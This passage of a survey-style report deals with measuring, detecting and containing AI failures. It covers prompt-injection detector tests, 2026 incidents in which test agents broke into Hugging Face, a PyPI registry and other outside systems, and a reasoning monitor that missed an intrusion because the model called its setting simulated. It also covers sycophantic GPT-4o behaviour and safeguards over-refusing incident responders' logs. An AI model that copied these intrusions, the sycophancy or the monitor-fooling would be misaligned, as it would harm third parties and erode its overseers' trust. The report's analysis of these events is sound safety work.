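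The estimate depends on how the developer defines a type. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* notes that grouping items by wording counts paraphrases as separate types and so inflates the estimate. If a second analyst decided that 10 of the 30 single cases belonged to types already on the list, the estimate would drop to 10%. A developer can get a low estimate by using broad categories, so it should publish the categories too. The estimate also doesn't measure how harmful the unseen types are. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from conditions that a developer has never sampled to those sampled too few times to rely on.

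Developers face another problem if they keep testing until the estimate looks low enough. The estimate varies by chance, so they will tend to stop when it happens to be too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a method based on betting.

In a simplified version of the method, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new failure type in each session is below 1%. A session without a new type multiplies the money by 1.01, and a session with one multiplies it by 0.01. If the true chance is 1% or more, these bets don't make money on average, and the probability that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. A developer can therefore check after every session and stop once the money reaches $20. If no new types appear, this takes about 300 sessions, the same number as the 3/n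 bound gives for 1%. The full method combines many bet sizes and starting points, because the chance of a new type falls as testing uncovers more of them. On a dataset of real sessions with coding agents, Li and colleagues obtained tighter upper bounds than a standard Good–Turing bound, even one that made no allowance for repeated checking.

### Attackers and updates

The 3/n bound, the Good–Turing estimate and the basic version of Li and colleagues' method all assume that test inputs are drawn independently from the same fixed distribution that the system will meet in use. Li and colleagues extend their method to tests whose inputs differ from real use in a known way, but attackers change the distribution in ways that nobody knows beforehand.

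Suppose an attack that always works makes up 0.001% of the inputs a tester draws from. A test of 3,000 inputs has a 97% chance of missing it, and if nothing else fails, the tester reports that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. Then someone posts the attack online, and soon 5% of inputs use it. The failure rate is now at least 5%, fifty times the reported bound, even though the bound was correct for the earlier inputs. Accidental failures don't usually spread like this, so these statistics are more trustworthy for them.

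Updates cause a different problem, because trials run before an update were run on a different system. Anthropic's harmless response rate, measured without standing instructions, fell from 96.94% for Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1, so failures rose from 3.06% to 5.33%. The rate hardly changed on claude.ai. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, citing OpenAI's system card, that the company also found that jailbreak resistance had worsened in its GPT-6.2 models and adjusted what they refuse.

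SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment of biological risks, describes a larger change. With OpenAI's outer filters switched off, an early variant of the model refused almost none of the requests in one test, unlike earlier models under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request, all within an assessment that lasted less than three weeks. Variants with all the production safeguards refused throughout, so someone who tested only the finished product would have missed both the weakness and its repair. The speed of the repair is evidence of resilience that neither refusal rate captures.

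Fixed prompts are worth keeping because a developer can rerun them after each update. For the statistical bounds, however, n goes back to zero after an update unless the developer can argue that the relevant behaviour did not change. Good–Turing counts have the same weakness, because once the developer has fixed some common types of failure, the old record no longer represents future failures.

### Withholding whole classes of attack

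To measure resistance to unlisted attacks more directly, testers can sort the known attacks into classes, leave one or more classes out of the training data, and test the finished defence on those. The withheld classes stand in for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the test measures resistance to novel failures, the top right cell of the grid. The same design would work for accidental faults, such as different kinds of corrupted data.

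*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) shows how much the choice of test examples can change a detector's score. The researchers trained a detector for prompt injection, in which hostile instructions reach a model through the text it processes. When they held back test examples at random, the detector classified 100.0% of them correctly. When they withheld three whole types of attack from training, accuracy fell to 75.5% (± 3.3 points). The random test was too easy, partly because 70.1% of its examples shared their first 50 characters with a training example.

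Other defences perform almost as well when some kinds of attack are left out of their training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. The study withheld four families of attack, one at a time, and the detector still caught 99.98% on average with no false alarms. In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% when it was trained on all three kinds of attack in the study. Both versions also refused about 10% of requests in a test for over-refusal.

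These results are compatible because the studies used different defences, attacks and metrics, and because a withheld class can be very different from the remaining ones or nearly a copy of them. Four families that all aim to extract hidden instructions may have much in common, which would make each easier to recognise for a defence trained on the other three. Testers also have to ensure that a defence can't succeed by using an irrelevant clue. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a test that withholds each of seven families in turn, along with the harmless sessions from the same computers, so that a detector gains nothing from having learned what normal activity on those machines looks like.

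The number of withheld attack families limits the conclusion far more than the number of prompts. In testing whether a defence will hold against the next new family, each family is one trial, however many prompts it contains. For a defence that holds against all four withheld families, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%, on the chance that another family drawn in the same way would defeat it. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 families without a defeat.

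## Detecting failures nobody had listed

If an attack or an accident gets past every defence, the harm continues at least until someone notices. Being able to switch off a chatbot in a minute helps little if it has already been leaking addresses for a month. New kinds of failure can take especially long to detect, because engineers design most monitors to detect symptoms they already know.

A common type of monitor counts errors. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an alert from a Microsoft monitor that marks a service as unhealthy if more than 4% of its calls fail within an hour. The alert also lists the reasons for the failures, so engineers could tell at once that an application's secret keys had expired. This monitor would miss a leaking chatbot, as the uptime monitor did during the Monday leak, because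 every fluent answer counts as a successful call. To distinguish a leak from a good answer, a person or another program has to check the text against some standard of what is unacceptable.

### Measures of detection

Besides the time to detect (D), four figures describe how well an operator detects failures.

- The operator's share of discoveries is the proportion of known failures that its own staff or monitors found before an outsider reported them.
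- The missed-alarm rate is the proportion of failures that set off no alarm.
- The false-alarm share is the proportion of alarms with no real failure behind them.
- Time from alarm to decision runs from the alarm until someone with the authority to halt the system decides whether to do so.

The time to detect continues after an alarm if nobody reads the alarm or if staff mistake it for something harmless. If staff understand it but spend a day discussing whether to halt the system, that day counts toward the time to contain.

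"False-alarm rate" can mean the share of harmless conversations that a monitor flags or the share of its alarms that are false, and the two can differ greatly when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations contain a real failure, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so its false-alarm rate is 1% by the first definition and 99% by the second. The second rate reflects what staff see when they read the alarms. A stricter threshold might flag 0.01% of harmless conversations and catch only half of the failures. Staff would then read about 100 false alarms and 50 true ones, but the monitor would miss 50 failures instead of 10. The number of false alarms is therefore hard to interpret without the number of missed failures, and vice versa.

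Missed alarms are harder to count because nobody notices some failures. Ecologists have a similar problem with animals, and they estimate a population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Suppose monitors found 40 failures last year and users reported 30, with 12 on both lists. Monitors then found 12 of the 30 failures that users reported, or 40%. If the two lists are independent, monitors also found about 40% of all failures, so the total is about 40 / 0.4 = 100, of which 42 are on neither list. In practice both methods tend to find the conspicuous failures, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

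An operator can also have one team plant faults without telling the people who run the monitors, then record how many faults those people find and how quickly. This applies the idea of withheld attack classes to detection. Someone still has to think of the planted faults, but the monitors' designers had not listed them.

### Microsoft's incidents, 2020 to 2024

Several of these figures come from older Microsoft records. Chen and colleagues analysed incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in the company's generative AI services, such as Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents that engineers had mitigated or resolved, and compared them with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

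| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people, not monitors, reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Company policy kept the real times secret, so a unit could be an hour or a day. The ratio still shows that AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long on average.

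The 38.3% is close to a missed-alarm rate, but the true rate was probably higher because the figure counts only failures that someone eventually found. "People" includes Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers, so the figure is not the share that outsiders found.

Some of the gap may have arisen because the services were new. About 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors had been adapted from monitors for other kinds of software. If that was the main cause, the gap should have narrowed since 2024. But Chen and colleagues note that users often reported invalid answers, which a monitor that counts failed calls will miss even when the service is mature. The data don't show how much each cause contributed to the gap.

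Responses were slower when people rather than monitors detected the incident. Engineers had to reassign 14.3% of the AI incidents reported by people to another team, compared with 9.3% of those reported by monitors. Incidents with a troubleshooting guide also ended sooner, and monitors' alerts often link to one. A novel failure is unlikely to have a guide. But AI incidents took longer than others of the same severity that were detected the same way, with or without a guide, so slow detection can't be the whole explanation. Diagnosis was also difficult, because gibberish from a model might come from a faulty chip, a wrong setting, a code bug or a customer's misuse.

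Chen and colleagues read the engineers' notes on a smaller set of serious incidents and classified the symptoms, causes and fixes by hand. Infrastructure problems caused 27.2% of these incidents, configuration problems 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, customers' usage 14.1% and operating errors 12.7%. Code changes made up 7.6% of the fixes. Engineers more often improvised (22.4%) or rolled back a change (15.2%), and 19.7% of the incidents ended without intervention, for instance when automatic retries succeeded. A code change takes time to write, test and release, so engineers under pressure preferred faster fixes. They could sometimes stop a failure before they understood its cause, which is encouraging for handling novel failures.

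Invalid output accounted for 14.5% of the serious incidents, including 3.8% in which content filters malfunctioned. This category is the closest to the leaking chatbot. Its true share is probably higher, because these are the failures that error-counting monitors miss most easily.

### Faults that made Claude's answers worse

More recent evidence comes from individual cases, which are too few to calculate rates from but have public dates. In August and September 2025, three faults degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. Three more affected Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in spring 2026. The dates come mainly from Anthropic's status record *Model output quality* (2025), InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), which summarises the company's postmortem, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

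| Fault | Began | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests to Sonnet 4 | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Corrupted output from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Compiler error affecting Haiku 3.5 and other models | 26 August 2025 | 5 September 2025 | 10 |
| Lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
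| Loss of earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

Anthropic didn't detect the misrouting until most of its 30 days had passed. It opened an incident in the first week of September 2025, so D was about four weeks and C at most a few days. By then the fault had peaked, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour of 31 August. The company had identified the root causes of all three faults by 12 September, and it credited detailed reports from users. At first, those reports hadn't pointed to any one cause because, according to Anthropic's explanation quoted by InfoQ, each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware at different rates.

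Some faults were found sooner. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) mentions an earlier notice in which the company said a fault in Opus 4 and 4.1 had lasted 56.5 hours.

Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, but found them hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problem at first. A bug that discarded earlier reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it. According to InfoQ (2026), many staff were also using a different version from the public one.

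Outsiders had fewer such obstacles. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls. Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on 14 April, nine days before the company published its explanation.

The first of the 2026 changes is a weak example of late detection, because Anthropic made it deliberately, announced it to users and expected slightly worse answers in return for speed. Engineers detected the problem with the third, an instruction to write less, fairly quickly. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but engineers already investigating the other complaints ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They removed the instruction four days after release.

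A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model passes half its test tasks, each version must attempt about 2,200 independent tasks for a fall of three percentage points to equal two standard errors. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number needed, but a small test suite will still miss many small declines.

These were mainly failures of quality, and users had good reason to complain about them. Users may not report a safety failure. If an update made a chatbot more willing to help with fraud, the people who benefited wouldn't report it, and their victims might never learn that a chatbot was involved. User reports are therefore a poor substitute for an operator's own checks for misuse.

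### Tests in which models entered real systems

In 2026, models from several companies broke into the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests for which the companies had deliberately switched off safeguards that protect their public products. The cases therefore can't show how often deployed models do such things. They are more useful as evidence about detection, because the companies published unusually exact dates.

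| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| January | Intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | |
| April | Earliest of three further intrusions | |
| 27 June | | OpenAI's monitor raises an alert; staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | | Second alert; OpenAI takes a compromised server offline |
| 9–13 July | | Agents break into Hugging Face, whose staff cut off their access |
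| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | | Third alert; OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 23 July | Review of test records begins; cybersecurity tests stop | |
| 24 July | Staff identify three intrusions | |
| 27 July | Company notifies the victims | |
| August | Staff find the January intrusion | |
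| September | Company discloses the January intrusion | |

#### Anthropic's late discoveries

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company started looking for cases because OpenAI had disclosed its own, not because of an alarm. Its staff reviewed 141,006 test runs, halted all cybersecurity tests on the first day and identified three intrusions on the second. For the earliest, D was about three months, and it could easily have been longer without OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic was at first able to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything, although in the most serious case the model had obtained access to several hundred rows of live data.

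An outside monitor caught part of one intrusion, in which a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically after about an hour, but fifteen real systems had already run it. Detecting a harmful package required no knowledge of AI tests, so a monitor for a known symptom limited the harm from a novel failure. Anthropic still learned of the case only from its own review.

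The July review also missed a case because the AI agent it relied on to search the records overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff noticed these runs in August while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The runs included the January intrusion, which had gone undetected for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known cases again and no others as severe. Finding all four is a useful check, but it is compatible with a search that misses up to 53% of such cases, by the formula used earlier for four withheld families of attack. The searchers also knew about the four in advance, so the uncertainty is probably larger.

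Gaps in monitoring explain much of the delay. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of records afterwards. It already monitored its internal coding agents more extensively, so three or seven months may be a poor guide to how long a similar failure would last elsewhere in the company.

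Anthropic also ran several monitors on the records of the three intrusions from its July report. Its new real-time monitors reliably detected the behaviour. The filters from its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three intrusions, and those from an autonomous mode of Claude Code would have blocked two. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning missed the PyPI case, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. A monitor that relies on the model's own account can repeat the model's error. The successes are also weaker evidence that the monitors would detect unlisted failures, because the intrusions were already a known failure mode when Anthropic ran these trials.

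#### OpenAI's early alarms

OpenAI had the opposite problem. Its monitors raised alarms weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, but responders were slow to recognize what the agents had done. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, test agents took over an internal software server on 26 June, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to agents that were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The server became unavailable late on 4 July, which led to another alert. Only then, about nine days after the takeover, did responders discover that the agents had administrator rights.

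A quick decision to carry on would shorten the average time from alarm to decision, so an operator could improve that figure by making this mistake. It should also report how many alarms its staff dismissed that later proved true. Anthropic describes a similar problem in training, where human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

It is unclear whether a halt on 27 June would have prevented the later intrusion. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts the June alert among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Another came in late May, when an internal team observed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission.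 In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand why those messages mattered. Like the customer who complained on a forum about the Monday leak, the internal team had noticed a problem without ending D.

Ordinary signs of network trouble, such as a port scan and a server outage, triggered the alerts. Monitoring for known symptoms can therefore detect a new kind of failure if it has familiar side effects, but staff still have to recognise that the cause is unfamiliar. OpenAI concluded that the agents' behaviour didn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incident. It now plans to specify in advance which behaviour staff must escalate and who can decide to halt a test.

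#### Who found the July intrusion

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to sort security signals from everyday noise, and that a combination of such signals revealed the attack. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the first recorded action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, after staff had cut network access. Detection and containment together thus took at most about four and a half days. Much of the attack fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

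OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI began investigating after an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about separate activity inside its own network. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that delay, agents read 956 stored secrets and created a new administrator account.

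The two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing evidence. OpenAI's responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI therefore took about 11 days to detect the intrusion into Hugging Face, and by then the attack had been over for a week. If Hugging Face had been as unaware of the intrusion as the organisations in Anthropic's cases were of theirs, the agents might have kept their access until OpenAI's investigation reached them.

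### When safeguards block the investigation

Hugging Face's responders first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial AI models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face writes that these safeguards could not tell a person responding to an attack from the attacker. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that they could run on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours and say it would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that the stolen credentials in the logs did not leave the company.

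Testers count refusing to process malicious code as resistance, and it may well prevent some attacks, but in this case it hindered another organisation's recovery. An over-refusal rate based on everyday harmless requests wouldn't capture this harm. To measure it, a developer needs test requests from real investigations, preferably with some way to verify who is asking.

Operators can reduce the risk themselves. Hugging Face recommends that, before an incident, they choose and check a model they can run on their own machines. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns against assuming that response tools will work on real attack material. Operators could test this in an afternoon or so by running a drill with logs from an old attack.

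## Stopping harm and returning to a safe state

Once staff know that a chatbot is leaking addresses, they can cut its access to customer records, switch to another model, restore last week's version or shut the service down. How quickly they can do each of these depends largely on what the operator prepared before the failure, and none is a complete fix.

### Four responses and their limits

| Response | What it needs in advance | What it leaves undone |
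|---|---|---|
| Restrict a feature | A separate switch for that feature | Harm through other features |
| Switch to another model | A tested substitute with enough capacity | Faults that both models share |
| Roll back | A kept earlier version that still works with current software | Data already changed, advice already followed |
| Shut down | A tested switch, someone authorised to use it at any hour, and a substitute for people who depend on the service | Copies outside the operator's control |

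The responses differ in how much staff must understand about the failure. To restrict a feature, they must know which feature is at fault. They can roll back if they know roughly when the trouble began, and shut down if they know only that there is trouble. Rollback and shutdown are therefore better suited to novel failures. But a rollback helps only if a recent change caused the fault. If users find a trick that works on every version of a model, restoring an earlier version won't stop it and may bring back faults that later versions had fixed.

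A restored model can also keep using damaged data. If the faulty version wrote wrong addresses into a customer database, the restored model will read them and pass them on. The operator then also needs to restore the database from a backup, which may erase correct entries customers have made since the backup.

No response in the table works once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer can take down the download page, but anyone with a copy can keep running the model, so the developer can't put an upper limit on time to contain.

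Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, went through two of these responses in one week of November 2026. First, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted one function by ordering the company's cars off freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The company then paused its whole San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

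### What engineers did in 156 incidents

In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Microsoft engineers Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) describe how they handled all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that customers use for inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Five engineers sorted the incidents by cause, and a check on 31 incidents found about 90% agreement between the original labels and new ones.

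| Cause | Incidents | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine, the software that runs the model | 94 (60%) | Timeouts, exhausted resources, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 31 (20%) | Faulty machines, misconfigured deployments |
| Model configuration | 25 (16%) | Missing or wrong request headers, invalid output |
| Operations | 6 (4%) | Trouble during rollouts, badly set alerts |

In 75 incidents (48%), engineers only monitored the problem, which was temporary or corrected itself. They applied a hotfix, an urgent change to code or settings, in 44 incidents (28%). They added computing capacity in 15, restarted machines in 14, redirected traffic to healthy servers in 7 and deleted a faulty deployment in one. The study has no separate category for rollbacks, so its figures are hard to compare with those of Chen and colleagues.

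Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues reported recovery times for the same incidents in a follow-up study, *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*. They measured time to mitigate from the onset of the failure, so it includes the time to detect.

| Month in 2025 | Median time to mitigate | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| April | 8 hours | 32 hours |
| May | 7 hours | 49 hours |
| June | 6 hours | 12 hours |

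The follow-up describes these times as reaching "up to 49 hours", but 49 hours is the 75th percentile, so about a quarter of May's incidents took at least that long. The engineers chose the two percentiles because they found them more useful for daily work than extreme outliers. That is reasonable for running a service, but some incidents last far longer than most, and the slowest quarter, which these percentiles leave out, probably accounts for most of the total time.

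They attribute the long times mainly to manual work, especially hotfixes, and recommend more automatic restarts and rerouting. This is plausible, but they break the times down by month, not by type of response. Difficult failures may both require a hotfix and take longer to fix. If so, automating the easy responses would help less than the comparison suggests.

Automatic monitors detected 115 of the incidents (74%) before customers reported them, but 61 of those needed no action. The monitors detected 54 (67%) of the 81 incidents that required engineers to act.

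The follow-up's clearest success is a change that keeps connections alive during long requests. For one selected customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.01% in May. There was no control group, although the engineers report similar improvements for other customers. Keeping a connection open prevents the timeout, so the change at least partly improves resistance, though the engineers present it as automated recovery.

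These mostly measure how soon customers could use the service again. About three quarters of the incidents produced a generic server error. Only about five of the 156 were classified as invalid output caused by a wrong configuration. An error message can do harm if someone urgently needs an answer, but it doesn't leak an address or recommend a dangerous dose.

### Outages at public AI services

Outsiders can study recovery through the status pages that AI companies publish. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected the published outages and incident reports of eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. They measured time to resolve from when staff started investigating an incident until staff declared it over, and time between failures from the start of one investigation to the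 start of the next.

One worked example is a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024. User complaints began to rise at around 17:30, and OpenAI started investigating at 17:56. Engineers identified the problem at 20:39, put a fix in place at 20:49 and declared the incident resolved at 20:56. The official time to resolve is three hours, which leaves out about the first 26 minutes. Diagnosis took 2.72 hours, compared with the usual 0.65 hours, and the repair took ten minutes. A fallback that worked without a diagnosis might have saved users most of the wait.

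Chu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's failures took longer to resolve than those of Anthropic's Claude but occurred less often. Simple averages from their outage counts lead to a different conclusion. In the table, an API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.

| Service | Outages | Days per outage | Minutes per outage | Minutes, with partial outages discounted |
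|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70 | 8.1 | 74 | 39 |
| Claude | 30 | 13.9 | 101 | 33 |
| OpenAI API | 104 | 12.5 | 76 | 32 |
| Anthropic API | 25 | 16.7 | 67 | 20 |
| Character.AI | 32 | 9.9 | 105 | 59 |

By these counts, ChatGPT had outages more often than Claude. One reason for the difference may be that the figures for time to resolve and time between failures come from incident reports, which include problems that never caused an outage. The ranking by duration depends on how one counts partial outages, which affect only some users. Claude's outages were longer if every minute counts equally, but ChatGPT's were longer if a minute of partial outage counts as 0.3 minutes, the weight OpenAI uses. A company could therefore choose a method that makes its record look better without reporting anything false.

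The services have changed a lot since 2024. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes an analysis of problems reported by US users. Ookla, a network-testing company, counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its median number of reports. Across four major AI apps, such days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Some of the rise may reflect growth in use, since more users file more reports.

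Like the uptime monitor during the Monday leak, all these figures measure the loss and return of service rather than the start and end of harm.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had caused harm while ChatGPT kept running normally. The update made the model, then ChatGPT's default, markedly sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

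| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Rollout begins |
| Friday 25 April | Rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable; late that night it changes the model's standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | Full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |

Time to detect was thus about three days. Time to contain was a few hours if the new instructions count as containment, and up to two days if only the full rollback does. OpenAI expected the instructions to remove much of the harm but did not publish a measurement of how much they removed. Although the earlier version was available, the rollback took a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid creating new problems.

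Users complained publicly during those days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI was watching user feedback along with its own signals, so the complaints probably helped, but its account doesn't show how much.

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy as a failure mode for some time, and researchers there were working on related problems, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured it. The new model generally did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, which is to be expected when a model flatters them. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the favourable results and released the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

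OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company was able to roll back the update before it fully understood the cause, which it was still investigating afterwards.

The rollback changed only future answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and some of them may have left a job or stopped a treatment because the model encouraged it. Nobody has published a count of people who did so. OpenAI promised improvements including sycophancy tests, an optional early trial for users and more weight for testers' judgement. Almost all are meant to catch the next bad update before or during its release. None sets a target for the speed of a rollback or provides a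 way to reach people who acted on bad advice.

### When a car's fallback does harm

In driverless car engineering, the *minimal risk condition* is the formal name for the state a car should reach when it can't safely continue its trip. Koopman (2024) explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the industry standard requires a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available.

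The difference mattered in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

| Seconds after the Cruise car's impact | Event |
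|---|---|
| 0.23 | The front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 | The software registers wheel slip and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

If the car had stayed where it was at 1.78 seconds, it would not have dragged the pedestrian. It dragged her while pulling over, which was meant as a safety measure. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the federal road-safety regulator, confirms that the software mistook the impact for a side collision and ordered the car to pull out of traffic. Cruise listed this response as the defect in all 950 copies of its driverless software and wrote that a car with the corrected version would have remained stationary.

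Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff before it moves after a collision. He suspects Cruise designed its cars to clear the road quickly because earlier breakdowns had blocked traffic and drawn heavy criticism. In the Cruise collision, wheel slip stopped the car before it could drag the woman underneath up to 100 feet, although the software never recognised that a person was there.

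Cruise's response as a company was much slower. An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, released by Cruise (2024), found that the first company-wide message about the dragging went out at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the collision. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but at least one employee said staff abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive".

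Cruise kept its fleet running. California suspended its permits on 24 October, and the company paused all driverless operations on 26 October, 23 days after the message. By then it had estimated that a similar collision could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. If the fleet had driven a million miles in those 23 days, the chance of another such collision would have been between 1% and 10%. Continuing may have added little risk, but Cruise could not have known this on 3 October, because the estimate took more than three weeks to produce.

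The higher collision rate in Cruise's range also fits its record better. Before the collision, the company had driven just over five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is 39% if they happen once per 10 million miles, but 5% if they happen once per 100 million.

### When many cars stop at once

Waiting for a person to confirm the next move might have spared the pedestrian in 2023, but the same kind of caution left Waymo cars stopped in the streets in December 2025.

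A power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion.

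A simple calculation shows how this can happen even if staff normally answer at once. If requests arrive at a rate of *a* per minute and staff can answer *s*, where *a* is larger, then after *t* minutes a new request has to wait

(a − s) × t / s

minutes. Suppose that staff can answer 20 requests a minute and usually receive 10. If a power cut raises this to 30, there are 550 cars in the queue after 55 minutes, and the next one waits 27.5 minutes. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism matches Waymo's description. A test with one car, or with fifty, would not reveal the problem.

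Stopped cars can also block one another, as Bryant Walker Smith noted of some Waymo cars in a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Staff may then have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

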